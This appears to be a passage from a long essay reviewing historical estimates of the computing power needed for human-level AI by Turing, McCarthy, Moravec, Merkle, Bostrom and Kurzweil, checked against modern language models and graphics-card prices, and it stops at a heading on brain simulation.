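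Turing's view on speed looks worse. Llama needs about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce each token (a word fragment), so the Manchester computer would have taken some 26 years per token, even with enough memory to hold the model. To write two tokens a second, a brisk typing pace, Llama needs more than a billion times that computer's speed. Part of the gap comes from Llama's dense design, which uses every parameter for every token. A program that looked up only what it needed could have a large store and still do little work per reply, but nobody has written one that converses nearly as well.

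### McCarthy's missing ideas

McCarthy put more emphasis on ideas than on the labour of writing programs. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which gave the field its name, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) granted that existing computers might be too slow and too small for many of the brain's higher functions. They added that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but researchers' inability to write programs that made full use of it.

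McCarthy's co-author Marvin Minsky put it differently in the early 1960s. He wrote that AI was limited both by the amount of qualified effort and by machines that still ruled out more ambitious experiments.

By the 1970s McCarthy no longer made the concession about hardware. Moravec remembers him joking that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a 1978 version that lists 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and three-tenths of the Manhattan Project's budget, but no computers.

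McCarthy held this view for the rest of his career. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a set of questions and answers for the public, he wrote that, in his opinion, "the computers of 30 years ago were fast enough" and people hadn't worked out how to program them. He acknowledged that some people thought AI needed much faster machines as well as new ideas.

McCarthy never put a number on this claim, but the date allows a rough estimate. Thirty years before 2007, AI laboratories had machines of about 1 MIPS with some 9 million bits of main memory, a hundredth of the memory Turing had asked for. The fastest computer in the world, the Cray-1, peaked at about 160 million FLOP/s. McCarthy's claim therefore puts the running compute for human-level AI below 10⁶ to 10⁸ operations a second. One copy of DeepSeek's R1 writing at 50 tokens a second uses at least 20,000 times as much, and R1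 is not human-level across most cognitive work.

McCarthy gave no date either, so there is no forecast to score. This was consistent with his view that AI needed new fundamental ideas and that nobody could predict when those would come.

### What would count against a low requirement

Every system that has come near human performance in conversation or mathematics has used far more compute than Turing or McCarthy thought necessary, but that doesn't rule out a better program using less.

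Chess shows how much a better program can reduce the computation a task needs. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion in 1997. In 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament at grandmaster level on a mobile phone, examining fewer than 20,000 a second. McCarthy had predicted this kind of reduction in 2007, arguing that chess programs were using computation as a substitute for understanding. But the phone was still hundreds of times faster than a 1 MIPS mainframe, and a large reduction in one game doesn't show that other tasks could be done on 1970s hardware.

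McCarthy's view of Go has held up less well. He called the poor play of Go programs a "scandalous weakness" and blamed it on researchers not understanding how people divide up a position. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, using neural networks trained on a huge number of positions. AlphaGo's new ideas were ways to make good use of a lot of compute.

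McCarthy held that whenever computers need a lot of computation to match people, their designers don't understand the mechanisms involved. That may well be true. But if every success that takes a lot of computation counts as a sign of ignorance, neither successes nor failures can count against the claim that a little computation would be enough.

A mathematical proof that the task needs some minimum amount of computation would settle the matter, but nobody has one for conversation, let alone for all cognitive work. Such proofs are hard to get even for well-defined problems. McCarthy mentions a related result, that there is no general way to prove a given program is the shortest that will do its job.

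Estimates of storage are easier to test than estimates of speed. Because the interrogator can ask about anything an ordinary adult would know, the machine has to store all of that knowledge or be able to work it out. If researchers showed that this knowledge takes 10¹¹ bits even when compressed as tightly as possible, Turing's estimate of 10⁹ bits would be too low for a game with determined interrogators, however good the program. It could still be enough for the five-minute version, where the machine can avoid some questions and get others wrong.

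Experimenters could also run the imitation game with smaller and smaller models and record the size at which interrogators start to identify the machine correctly more than 70% of the time. Turing's guess would look better if that size kept falling year after year, and worse if it levelled off at a hundred times his figure despite a decade of serious effort. The same reasoning applies to McCarthy's claim about speed, but his target is so much broader that a levelling-off would take longer to recognise.

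The evidence so far leans against McCarthy. Researchers had only small computers, so they had every reason to look for programs that would make those machines intelligent, and they spent decades looking without success. A 1 MIPS machine was far too slow to do even simple stereo vision in real time, which led Moravec to start measuring how much compute was needed instead. Turing's storage estimate has held up better, mainly because his goal was far short of human-level AI.

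## Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec's best-known estimate is that a computer needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to match the human brain. He expected a $1,000 machine to reach that speed in the 2020s. His first figure, from the 1970s, was a hundred times lower, and he twice raised it tenfold as he changed his method.

### From 10¹² to 10¹⁴

In the 1970s Moravec was trying to make a robot see with a PDP-10, a mainframe that carried out just under a million instructions per second. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared the machine with the brain by counting switching events. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing a thousand times per second, for a total of 4 × 10¹³ switches per second. The PDP-10 reached at most 10⁷ on a comparable measure. He estimated that the brain was equivalent to roughly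 a million PDP-10s, or 10¹² instructions per second.

Moravec also estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations, such as sharpening, to a million-pixel image every second. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to an image that size, so matching human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He cut this to about 100,000 because a program needn't apply every operation to every part of an image.

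In about 1976, Moravec was far too optimistic in expecting that $1 million would buy the computing power of a million PDP-10s within ten years. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) put the Cray-2, a leading supercomputer of the late 1980s, at a billion operations a second, a thousandth of the speed he had wanted. The machine cost more than $10 million.

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec started again from the retina, estimating 10⁹ operations per second for it and 10¹³ for the whole brain. He later recalled that he had scaled up by the number of neurons. The neuron counts in his 1997 paper give the brain only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so the 1988 estimate must have used a larger ratio. In the 1990s he switched to scaling by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much bigger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴ operations per second for the brain.

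| Year | Brain (operations per second) | Method | When the hardware would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 10¹² | Switching events | About 1986, for $1 million |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | Retina, by neuron count | About 2028, for $10,000 |
| 1997 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, by volume | 2020s, for $1,000 |
| 1999 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, by weight | 2029 to 2039 |
| 2004 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, by volume | About 2030, for $1,000 |
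| 2008 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, by weight | 2028 to 2038 |

Most of these dates are for hardware, and Moravec usually expected the intelligence to take longer. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach humanlike competence in forty years, or about 2038.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010. But *Mind Children* gave that date for a $10 million supercomputer reaching 10¹³ operations per second, and put human equivalence forty years away. The supercomputer forecast came true early, since by 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine of that speed for about $6 million.

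### The calculation

The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Besides light-sensitive cells it contains circuits that pick out edges and movement, and about a million nerve fibres carry the results to the brain. Each fibre covers its own small patch of the image and delivers about ten results a second. Moravec knew from robot vision that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in a video image. For the retina, that gives

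$$10^{6} \text{ detections} \times 100 \text{ instructions} \times 10 \text{ per second} = 10^{9} \text{ per second} = 1{,}000 \text{ MIPS}$$

and for a brain 100,000 times as large,

$$1{,}000 \text{ MIPS} \times 100{,}000 = 100 \text{ million MIPS} = 10^{14} \text{ per second}$$

This method is attractive because it starts from what the tissue achieves, so it doesn't require knowing how a neuron works. When the paper came out, several readers, including the economist Robin Hanson (1998, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*), sent in objections, which Moravec answered. One reader complained that Moravec had ignored the elaborate structures inside each neuron. He replied that the retina's performance already includes the contribution of every mechanism in it, unless the retina produces results that no one yet suspects.

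The figure of 100 instructions holds only for efficient code. In 1976 Moravec noted that a program in interpreted Lisp, the favourite language of AI researchers, would need 10 to 100 times as many computers as hand-tuned code. He added that circuits rewired for the task would need far fewer.

The factor of 100,000 is less secure than the other numbers. In his later articles Moravec compared a 1,500-gram brain with 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina, a ratio of 75,000. He assumed that the retina was about two centimetres across, with an area of about 3 square centimetres, and that its circuitry was a tenth of a millimetre thick. Textbooks give the human retina an area of about 11 square centimetres. At the same thickness the circuitry would weigh about 0.11 grams, the ratio would fall to 14,000, and the brain would need 1.4 × 10¹³ operations per second, which is close to his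 1988 figure.

### Does the rest of the brain compute like the retina?

Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a study of brain emulation, doubted that the retina was representative of the brain. The retina is highly optimised and repetitive, and it has to be flat to work. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, which could do much more computing in the same space.

Sandberg based his own estimate on cortical columns, which are groups of about 100 neurons. He counted 10⁸ columns, each connected to 1% of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals per second on each link and one instruction per signal, the cortex needs 10¹⁶ instructions per second. This is a hundred times Moravec's figure.

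He also thought Moravec should have scaled by neuron count, and that this would show the estimate to be one or two orders of magnitude too small. That seems to be a mistake, because by his own count the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would make Moravec's figure too large.

Moravec replied that evolution can as easily make two small neurons as one twice the size, at the same cost in materials and energy. It should therefore get the most computing out of each cubic millimetre, however many neurons that takes. He admitted that the error could go either way. Vision is so important that the retina may be better optimised than the average tissue, which would make his estimate too high. But the retina also has to be thin and transparent, and tissue without that constraint may compute more, which would make it too low. He rejected Sandberg's way of counting because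 the same number of switching events can produce very different amounts of useful computation. (His own estimate of 1976 had counted switching events.)

Even if Moravec was right about evolution, a computer could need very different numbers of instructions to match equal volumes of brain tissue doing different work. In 1991 he wrote that average computers were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perception. The ratio of instructions to tissue therefore differs by a factor of a trillion between those two tasks, and Moravec measured it only for an early stage of vision. He had reason to choose vision, since evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect it and almost none to perfect arithmetic. But language and planning are also recent, and in 1997 nobody had a program for either that was good enough to use for such a measurement.

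Such programs now exist, and they use less computation than he estimated for the brain. One copy of DeepSeek's R1 uses about 4% of Moravec's figure, and if Nesov's guess at the size of Anthropic's Opus 4.x models is right, they would use nearly half. This is consistent with 10¹⁴ being enough, though no system has yet done all of a person's cognitive work at that rate, let alone controlled a body as well as a person does.

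### The check against Deep Blue

Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were worth

$$(2 \times 10^{8}) \times 16{,}000 = 3.2 \times 10^{12} \text{ per second} \approx 3 \text{ million MIPS}$$

Deep Blue's computing power was about one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the human brain. Deep Blue had played Garry Kasparov roughly as an equal, which is consistent with Moravec's figure if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec found that plausible for the best player in history.

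But Moravec had no independent measurement of how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. If Deep Blue had needed only a thousandth of the computing power he estimated for the brain, he could have called an efficiency of one in a thousand plausible too. The result would have counted against his estimate only if the machine had needed more than 100 million MIPS.

Later chess programs make the check look weaker. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish would play at Kasparov's level on a 486 home computer from 1994, which ran at less than 100 MIPS, or under a millionth of Moravec's figure for the brain. The same reasoning would now imply that Kasparov used less than a millionth of his brain's power. The one-thirtieth figure reflected the chess software of 1997 rather than how much of his brain Kasparov used, so it doesn't support the retina estimate.

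### When $1,000 bought 10¹⁴ operations per second

Whether the hardware forecast came true depends on what counts as an operation and what the $1,000 has to cover. Moravec's instructions included adding two ten-digit numbers, which takes roughly 32 bits of precision. The fastest cheap hardware of the 2020s is the graphics card, a computer part made for video games that does thousands of similar calculations at once. The table gives Nvidia's launch prices and peak speeds for the card alone. The 16-bit column gives speeds for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation.

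| Card | Launch | Price | 32-bit FLOP/s | 16-bit FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | 2020 | $699 | 3.0 × 10¹³ | 6.0 × 10¹³ |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | $1,599 | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| RTX 5080 | 2025 | $999 | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

The RTX 5080 costs just under $1,000 and exceeds 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16 bits, which is precise enough to run most AI models. At 32 bits it reaches a little over half of 10¹⁴. The rest of the computer roughly doubles the price, but inflation nearly offsets this, since $1,000 in 1997 had about the buying power of $2,000 in 2025. By this measure, Moravec's forecast came true in about 2025 at 16 bits and was within a factor of two at 32 bits. That is impressive for a forecast made 28 years earlier, when an ordinary home computer was about a million times too slow.

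Moravec's forecast came true because of specialised hardware, which he hadn't counted on. An ordinary desktop processor of the 2020s reaches about a million MIPS, a hundredth of the target. In 1998 the engineer Dan Clemmensen had pointed out that the cheap machine need not be a general-purpose computer. Moravec accepted that special hardware sometimes helps but thought its advantage "may be fleeting".

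His forecast for memory failed. He estimated that the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) hold about a byte each, or 100 million megabytes in all. Computers had long had about one megabyte for each MIPS, so he expected them to reach the brain's memory capacity at about the same time as its speed. The RTX 5080 has no more memory than the PlayStation 5, and 100 million megabytes of working memory still costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

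Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American in 2008 and put online in 2009, said that closing the gap would take "only about 20 or 30 years". It updated a 1999 article of the same name, in which he gave 30 or 40 years, so the end date had moved about a year earlier. Katja Grace (2015), who studies AI forecasts, thought he had lengthened his forecast because computing costs were falling more slowly. But Moravec hadn't reported a slowdown in computing per dollar. He wrote that computers for robots had stopped getting cheaper and were getting faster instead.

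Grace disagreed with the $1,000 threshold because a computer that did a $50-an-hour job day and night for three years would be worth about $1 million, so somebody should buy one long before the price fell to $1,000. She estimated that by 2015, renting enough hardware to match Moravec's figure cost about $3 an hour. The robot revolution had not begun, although she wrote that it should have if his estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software.

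### Does AI keep pace with affordable hardware?

Moravec claimed more broadly that AI improves as fast as researchers get access to faster computers. His main evidence was the long period when researchers had only 1 MIPS. Moravec (1998) explained in *Power and Presence* that computing got cheaper, but the price of the machines AI researchers could afford fell just as fast, from $10 million in the 1960s to $10,000 in the late 1980s. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year. Computers began to read print and take dictation, and in 1995 a vehicle with a 25-MIPS laptop drove itself for more than 95% of a trip across the United States.

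Slow hardware held back Moravec's own work on software. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) describes a program for steering a robot vehicle that took several minutes to process each picture. Testing a change took hours, and testing any idea that needed 100 times more computation would have taken weeks, so he left many promising ideas untested.

McCarthy, who thought existing computers were fast enough, pointed out in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that by Moravec's figures a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, about two days. Anyone with the right program could therefore already have demonstrated such processing. Nobody did, which suggests that researchers lacked the program as well as the speed.

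Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI progressed. If it was the typical researcher's, then firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest should speed up AI. If it was the most powerful computer that any AI researcher had, Moravec needed to show that its speed had also stayed at 1 MIPS. Hanson believed that some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a large parallel computer, before 1990.

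He also suspected that Moravec's examples were unrepresentative. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech and vision because those fields seemed to need fast computers. They had chosen problems limited by how much a program knew, and there was no particular reason to expect progress on those to follow from faster hardware.

Moravec answered that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer. In 1992 he had tried a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while his desktop computer ran at 20. He said that giving all the field's equipment to 1% of its laboratories would have put them about seven years ahead, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's logic, concentrating the equipment would have increased progress even with that cut.

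Moravec then sketched a model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers get enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with supercomputers get it in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Moravec thereby conceded that progress depends on the number of researchers as well as on their hardware. Hanson said the model still needed a formula for how the two combine, and Moravec didn't supply one.

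Moravec argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs terabytes of accumulated information as well as trillions of operations a second. Hanson asked whether this information could be collected fast enough to keep pace with hardware. Moravec hoped a commercial robot industry would collect it.

Evidence from language models has since supported Moravec on this point. More compute has let them absorb more knowledge from their training text, so problems that seemed limited by knowledge turned out to be limited by computing power too.

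Moravec's predictions about robots have held up much less well. In 1999 he predicted that by 2010 robots with the mental power of a lizard, about 5,000 MIPS, would do simple chores such as dusting and taking out the rubbish. Desktop computers passed 10,000 MIPS by 2008, but no such robot was on sale in 2010. The 2008 article kept the date but raised the lizard figure to 20,000 MIPS. It also raised the figure for a guppy, his standard for a robot that finds its own way around, from 1,000 MIPS to 10,000, but left the human figure at 100 million. Since he could raise the guppy figure tenfold without changing the human one, the scale is too loose to predict what a given computer will be able to do.

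### The missing cost of training

Moravec's method estimates only the compute needed to run a mind that has already learned. Learning also matters less in the retina than in most of the brain, so measuring the retina doesn't indicate how much compute learning takes. A computer doing 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could run many of today's models if it had enough memory, but a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take it about 32,000 years.

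Even the factory supercomputers he imagined, 1,000 times as fast as his figure for the brain, would need 32 years for that run. Finishing in nine months would require a machine about 40,000 times as fast as that figure.

Moravec tied his date to what a $1,000 computer could do, but the systems that came closest to human-level AI depended on how much a company would spend on one training run. In a 1998 exchange, a reader named David Villa asked why nobody would put $20 million into a computer for AI. Moravec thought it would take at least hundreds of millions, and that no one saw enough promise in AI to pay that much. Computers improved exponentially with time but only linearly with money, so he was content to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". The rapid growth in training compute since 2020 has come largely from companies spending far more. 32-bit speed per dollar rose by only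 about a third over the five years from the RTX 3080 to the RTX 5080.

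## Synapse counts by Merkle, Bostrom and Kurzweil

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil all estimated how much computing the brain does as it runs by counting its synapses. They treated each signal crossing a synapse as a small calculation, and got between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, 100 to 1,000 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil later made one of the best-known AI forecasts, that human-level AI would arrive by 2029.

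### The arithmetic

The method multiplies four numbers:

$$\text{neurons} \times \text{connections per neuron} \times \text{signals per second} \times \text{operations per signal}$$

Bostrom (1997) gave a value for each. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits of information per signal. If one bit counts as one operation, that makes

$$10^{11} \times 5{,}000 \times 100 \times 5 = 2.5 \times 10^{17} \text{ per second}$$

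which he wrote as 10¹⁷. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, had started from the total number of synapses. Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) assumed 1,000 connections per neuron.

| | Merkle | Bostrom | Kurzweil, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Signals per second | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Operations per signal | 1 | 5 | 1 |
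| Total per second | 10¹⁶ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

Merkle's and Kurzweil's totals differ only by a factor of two, partly by luck. Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses as Kurzweil but one-twentieth the signal rate, so the two differences nearly cancel.

Kurzweil's 200 signals per second is also a maximum. He assumed that a synapse needs about five milliseconds to reset, and he calculated his total with all 100 trillion synapses signaling at that maximum rate. Most later estimates of the average rate in the cortex are around one signal per second or lower. Replacing 200 with 1 cuts his total to 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's.

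Other plausible inputs give a higher estimate. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil mentioned that reproducing a neuron's more complicated behaviour might take 1,000 calculations per signal. Combining that figure with Merkle's synapse count and Kurzweil's signal rate gives 2 × 10²⁰. The method can therefore give estimates from 10¹⁴ to 2 × 10²⁰, a spread of more than six orders of magnitude. Hardly any of that spread comes from the number of neurons, the only input researchers have measured well.

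### Merkle's check from energy

Besides counting synapses, Merkle made a retina estimate like Moravec's. He assumed that each of a million nerve fibres carries 100 results per second and that each result takes 100 additions, which gives 10¹⁰ additions per second. By his count, the brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁴ additions per second.

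His third estimate started from the brain's power supply. Many nerve fibres have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and a nerve impulse jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges a stretch of the fibre like a tiny capacitor, which costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times (9 \times 10^{-13} \text{ farads}) \times (0.11 \text{ volts})^2 \approx 5 \times 10^{-15} \text{ joules}$$

The brain uses about 25 watts, and Merkle allowed 10 watts for computation. That pays for at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second.

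To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle reasoned that a person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds. At a millisecond per synapse, the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in a row in that time, while travelling about 100 millimetres. This gives one synapse per millimetre and, since a jump covers about a millimetre, one synapse operation per jump.

The energy estimate is the most useful of the three because it implies a signal rate instead of requiring a guess at one. If the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses and enough energy for 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, each synapse passes two signals per second on average, a fifth of the rate Merkle assumed in his own count. The estimate's weak step is the distance it assumes between synapses. Merkle followed a single path through the brain, but real fibres branch, and a branch can have a synapse every few thousandths of a millimetre. Such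 short distances would raise the limit on operations per second, although fibres without a sheath also use more energy.

Merkle estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second. When a reader, Thomas Donaldson, asked what use the estimate was, Merkle (1989) replied that it mainly implied that hardware would soon outperform the brain by a large margin. He gave no date for human-level AI and called the software a major challenge.

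### Bostrom's dates

Bostrom used the estimate from the synapse count as an upper bound and Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower bound. He thought the actual requirement might be well below the upper bound because large groups of neurons often fire together to produce a signal that stands out from the noise, which makes much of their signalling redundant.

He then extrapolated from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, assuming that speeds would double every 12 or 18 months. Supercomputers would then reach his lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and his upper bound between 2015 and 2024. (The upper-bound dates fit the unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which takes a little over 17 doublings.) He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for access to such machines.

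These forecasts were right. In a 2005 postscript to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁷ in 2018 and 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site could now supply the upper figure about a thousand times over, so a shortage of compute to run one brain can't be holding back human-level AI.

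On software, Bostrom made what he called "a wild guess" that neuroscientists might understand the brain's learning methods well enough to copy them by about 2012, but they still don't. He also doubted backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each parameter in a neural network should change, because he thought it scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. In 2012 a far larger network trained with backpropagation won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and developers still use the method to train the largest models.

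Bostrom used this to make a case for expecting superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, by about 2033. In 2008 he added that he put the probability of superintelligence by that date below 50%.

### Kurzweil's revision

Kurzweil called his 1999 figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ "conservatively high" and said that other estimates were one to three orders of magnitude lower. In 2005 he changed his method. He took models that did roughly what a brain region does, without simulating every neuron, and scaled up the computation they needed to the whole brain.

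| Region modelled | Cost of the model (per second) | Scaled up by | Whole brain (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (Moravec) | 10⁹ | Weight | 10¹⁴ |
| Hearing: locating a sound (Lloyd Watts) | 10¹¹ | At least 0.1% of neurons | 10¹⁴ |
| Part of the cerebellum (University of Texas) | 10⁸ for 10,000 neurons | Number of neurons | 10¹⁵ |

Kurzweil took the agreement between these results as support for the method. To be conservative, he used 10¹⁶ in his forecasts, which is 10 to 100 times what the models implied. He used a much higher figure, 10¹⁹, for copying a particular person's mind.

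The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the three models cover early stages of sensing, and as with Moravec's estimate, the rest of the brain may not compute in the same way. The third covers the cerebellum, where most neurons are tiny cells with only a handful of inputs. A typical neuron in the cortex has thousands of inputs, so the compute needed per neuron may be quite different in the cortex.

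### The price forecast

In 1999 Kurzweil expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2020. He started from neural-network chips that in 1997 performed 2 billion connection calculations per second for $2,000. If that doubled every year, 23 doublings would give

$$(2 \times 10^{9}) \times 2^{23} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{16}$$

which is for $2,000 of chips, so the $1,000 computer was already a slight stretch. For a conventional computer he allowed until 2025. In 2005 he again said 2020 for $1,000, with the lower target of 10¹⁶.

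The forecast was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. In 2020 Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card delivered about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000 at 16 bits, less than a hundredth of the 2005 target of 10¹⁶ and about 1/230 of the original one. The RTX 5080, released in 2025, reached about 1/90 of the 2005 target. With 4-bit arithmetic and Nvidia's most favorable assumptions, it comes within a factor of six.

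Kurzweil's mistake was to overestimate how fast speed per dollar would grow. It doubled about 16 times between 1997 and 2020, or once every 17 months. That was seven fewer doublings than he expected, a shortfall of a factor of 128. But he correctly expected cheap computing to come from massively parallel chips suited to neural networks, which Moravec had doubted.

Rental prices are a better guide to when this much computing became useful. Grace estimated that 10¹⁶ FLOP/s cost about $1,000 an hour in 2015 and expected the price to fall tenfold every four years or so. In 2025, ten H100 chips provided roughly that speed for $20 to $30 an hour. The price had fallen more slowly than she expected, but it was below the hourly cost of many skilled workers.

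### The 2029 forecast

Kurzweil's prediction of a machine that passes the Turing test by the end of 2029 comes with unusually precise rules, because he bet on it. His opponent was Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, and according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), $20,000 is at stake. As Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out, three judges each interview a computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece. The computer has to meet two conditions:

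1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. When the judges rank the four for humanness, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

This test is much harder than the five-minute game that GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, because each interview lasts two hours and a committee chooses the judges, who will presumably know what to ask. The longer Finnish games are a closer comparison. Judges in those games were wrong about as often as they were right, which suggests that a well-prepared system would have a good chance. The bet is still open. In response to a question by Barnett (2020), forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus at one point gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass in time.

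Kurzweil hasn't tried to win his bet by accepting an easier test. After claims in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, he complained of "premature announcements" and insisted on the right rules.

Kurzweil has since also set a higher standard for human-level AI. Under the rules of his bet, passing the Turing test counts as proof of human-level intelligence. In a talk summarised in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, he says that the Turing test only requires matching an ordinary person, whereas human-level AI needs expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine them. He told Science Friday in 2024 that he had predicted both milestones for 2029 in 1999.

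Kurzweil hasn't changed his date for human-level AI. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he again gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, by which he means people expanding their intelligence a millionfold by merging with AI. On the Moonshots podcast, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he contrasted his date with Elon Musk's prediction of 2026 and said people "really won't be convinced in 2026".

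He was right about that, since the AI systems of December 2026 still can't do most paid remote work to a professional standard. But they are improving fast, and his deadline is three years away. The Turing test forecast will probably come true, while the one about expertise in thousands of fields could turn out right or wrong.

Kurzweil's predicted date of 2029 was 30 years away when he first gave it and is now three years away. It therefore doesn't fit very well with the economist John Quiggin's joke, in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away.

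### Did software follow hardware?

Kurzweil allowed about a decade between the $1,000 computer and software that could make it think. He acknowledged that the software was the controversial part of his forecast. He was optimistic mainly because he expected researchers to learn the brain's methods by scanning it. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* quotes him saying that the resolution of brain scans was roughly doubling every year and that models of a few dozen brain regions already existed.

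AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objected that Kurzweil showed only that this understanding was growing fast. He never compared its growth with that of hardware or measured how many years of progress remained, so his argument did not establish that the software would be ready by 2029.

Developers trained neural networks on huge amounts of text and didn't need a map of the brain. This is closer to another idea in the 1999 book, that neural networks could learn most of what they know on their own in the right learning environment. Faster hardware was essential. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) questioned both Kurzweil's estimate of the brain and his growth rate, but pointed out that sound ideas from the 1990s had been unworkable on slow computers and began to succeed once researchers had graphics chips.

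Better software did follow faster hardware, but not in the order Kurzweil expected. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s to write at typing speed, less than a ten-thousandth of his 1999 estimate for the brain. Interrogators couldn't reliably tell it from a person in five minutes. It was released when $1,000 still bought only about a hundredth of the computing power he thought a brain needed.

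Like Moravec's estimate, the synapse count gives no figure for training, which turned out to be the expensive part.

### A good date from a bad derivation

If human-level AI arrives around 2029, Kurzweil will have been right partly for the wrong reasons. His price forecast was off by a factor of a hundred, and brain scanning didn't supply the software. Correcting only the price forecast would have made his date less accurate. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 17 months, starting from the RTX 3080, it reaches 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in about 2030, and adding his extra decade for software gives 2040. The slower growth since 2020 would push that date later still.

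Kurzweil's best reply is that the date never depended on the exact numbers. He wrote in 2005 that if he had underestimated the brain's computing capacity by a factor of a thousand, the delay would be only about eight years, and if by a factor of a million, about fifteen. He also said in Barcelona that the real gain in computing is the gain in hardware multiplied by the gain in software. On that view, better algorithms can make up for a hundredfold shortfall in hardware within a few years.

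Kurzweil says that several hundred experts came to a conference at Stanford in 2000 to discuss his forecast, and that about 80% of them agreed human-level AI would come but expected it to take a hundred years. Anyone who simply assumed that computing power would keep growing exponentially, and that AI would benefit, did much better.

This is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't support the synapse count. The eight-year figure assumes that growth keeps speeding up. At the actual pace up to 2020, a thousandfold error would delay the date by 14 years. On Kurzweil's own figures, raising the requirement from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations per second would have moved the forecast only from 2029 to about 2037. Because the date depends so weakly on the requirement, it can't show that 10¹⁶ was right.

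## Carlsmith's estimate and the cost of simulating a brain

Simulating a brain may take far more computation than matching its abilities. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings, because the models don't process information the way a brain does. Carlsmith concluded in 2020 that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to do the brain's tasks. Estimates for simulating a brain run from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail the simulation has to include.

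### Why copying costs more

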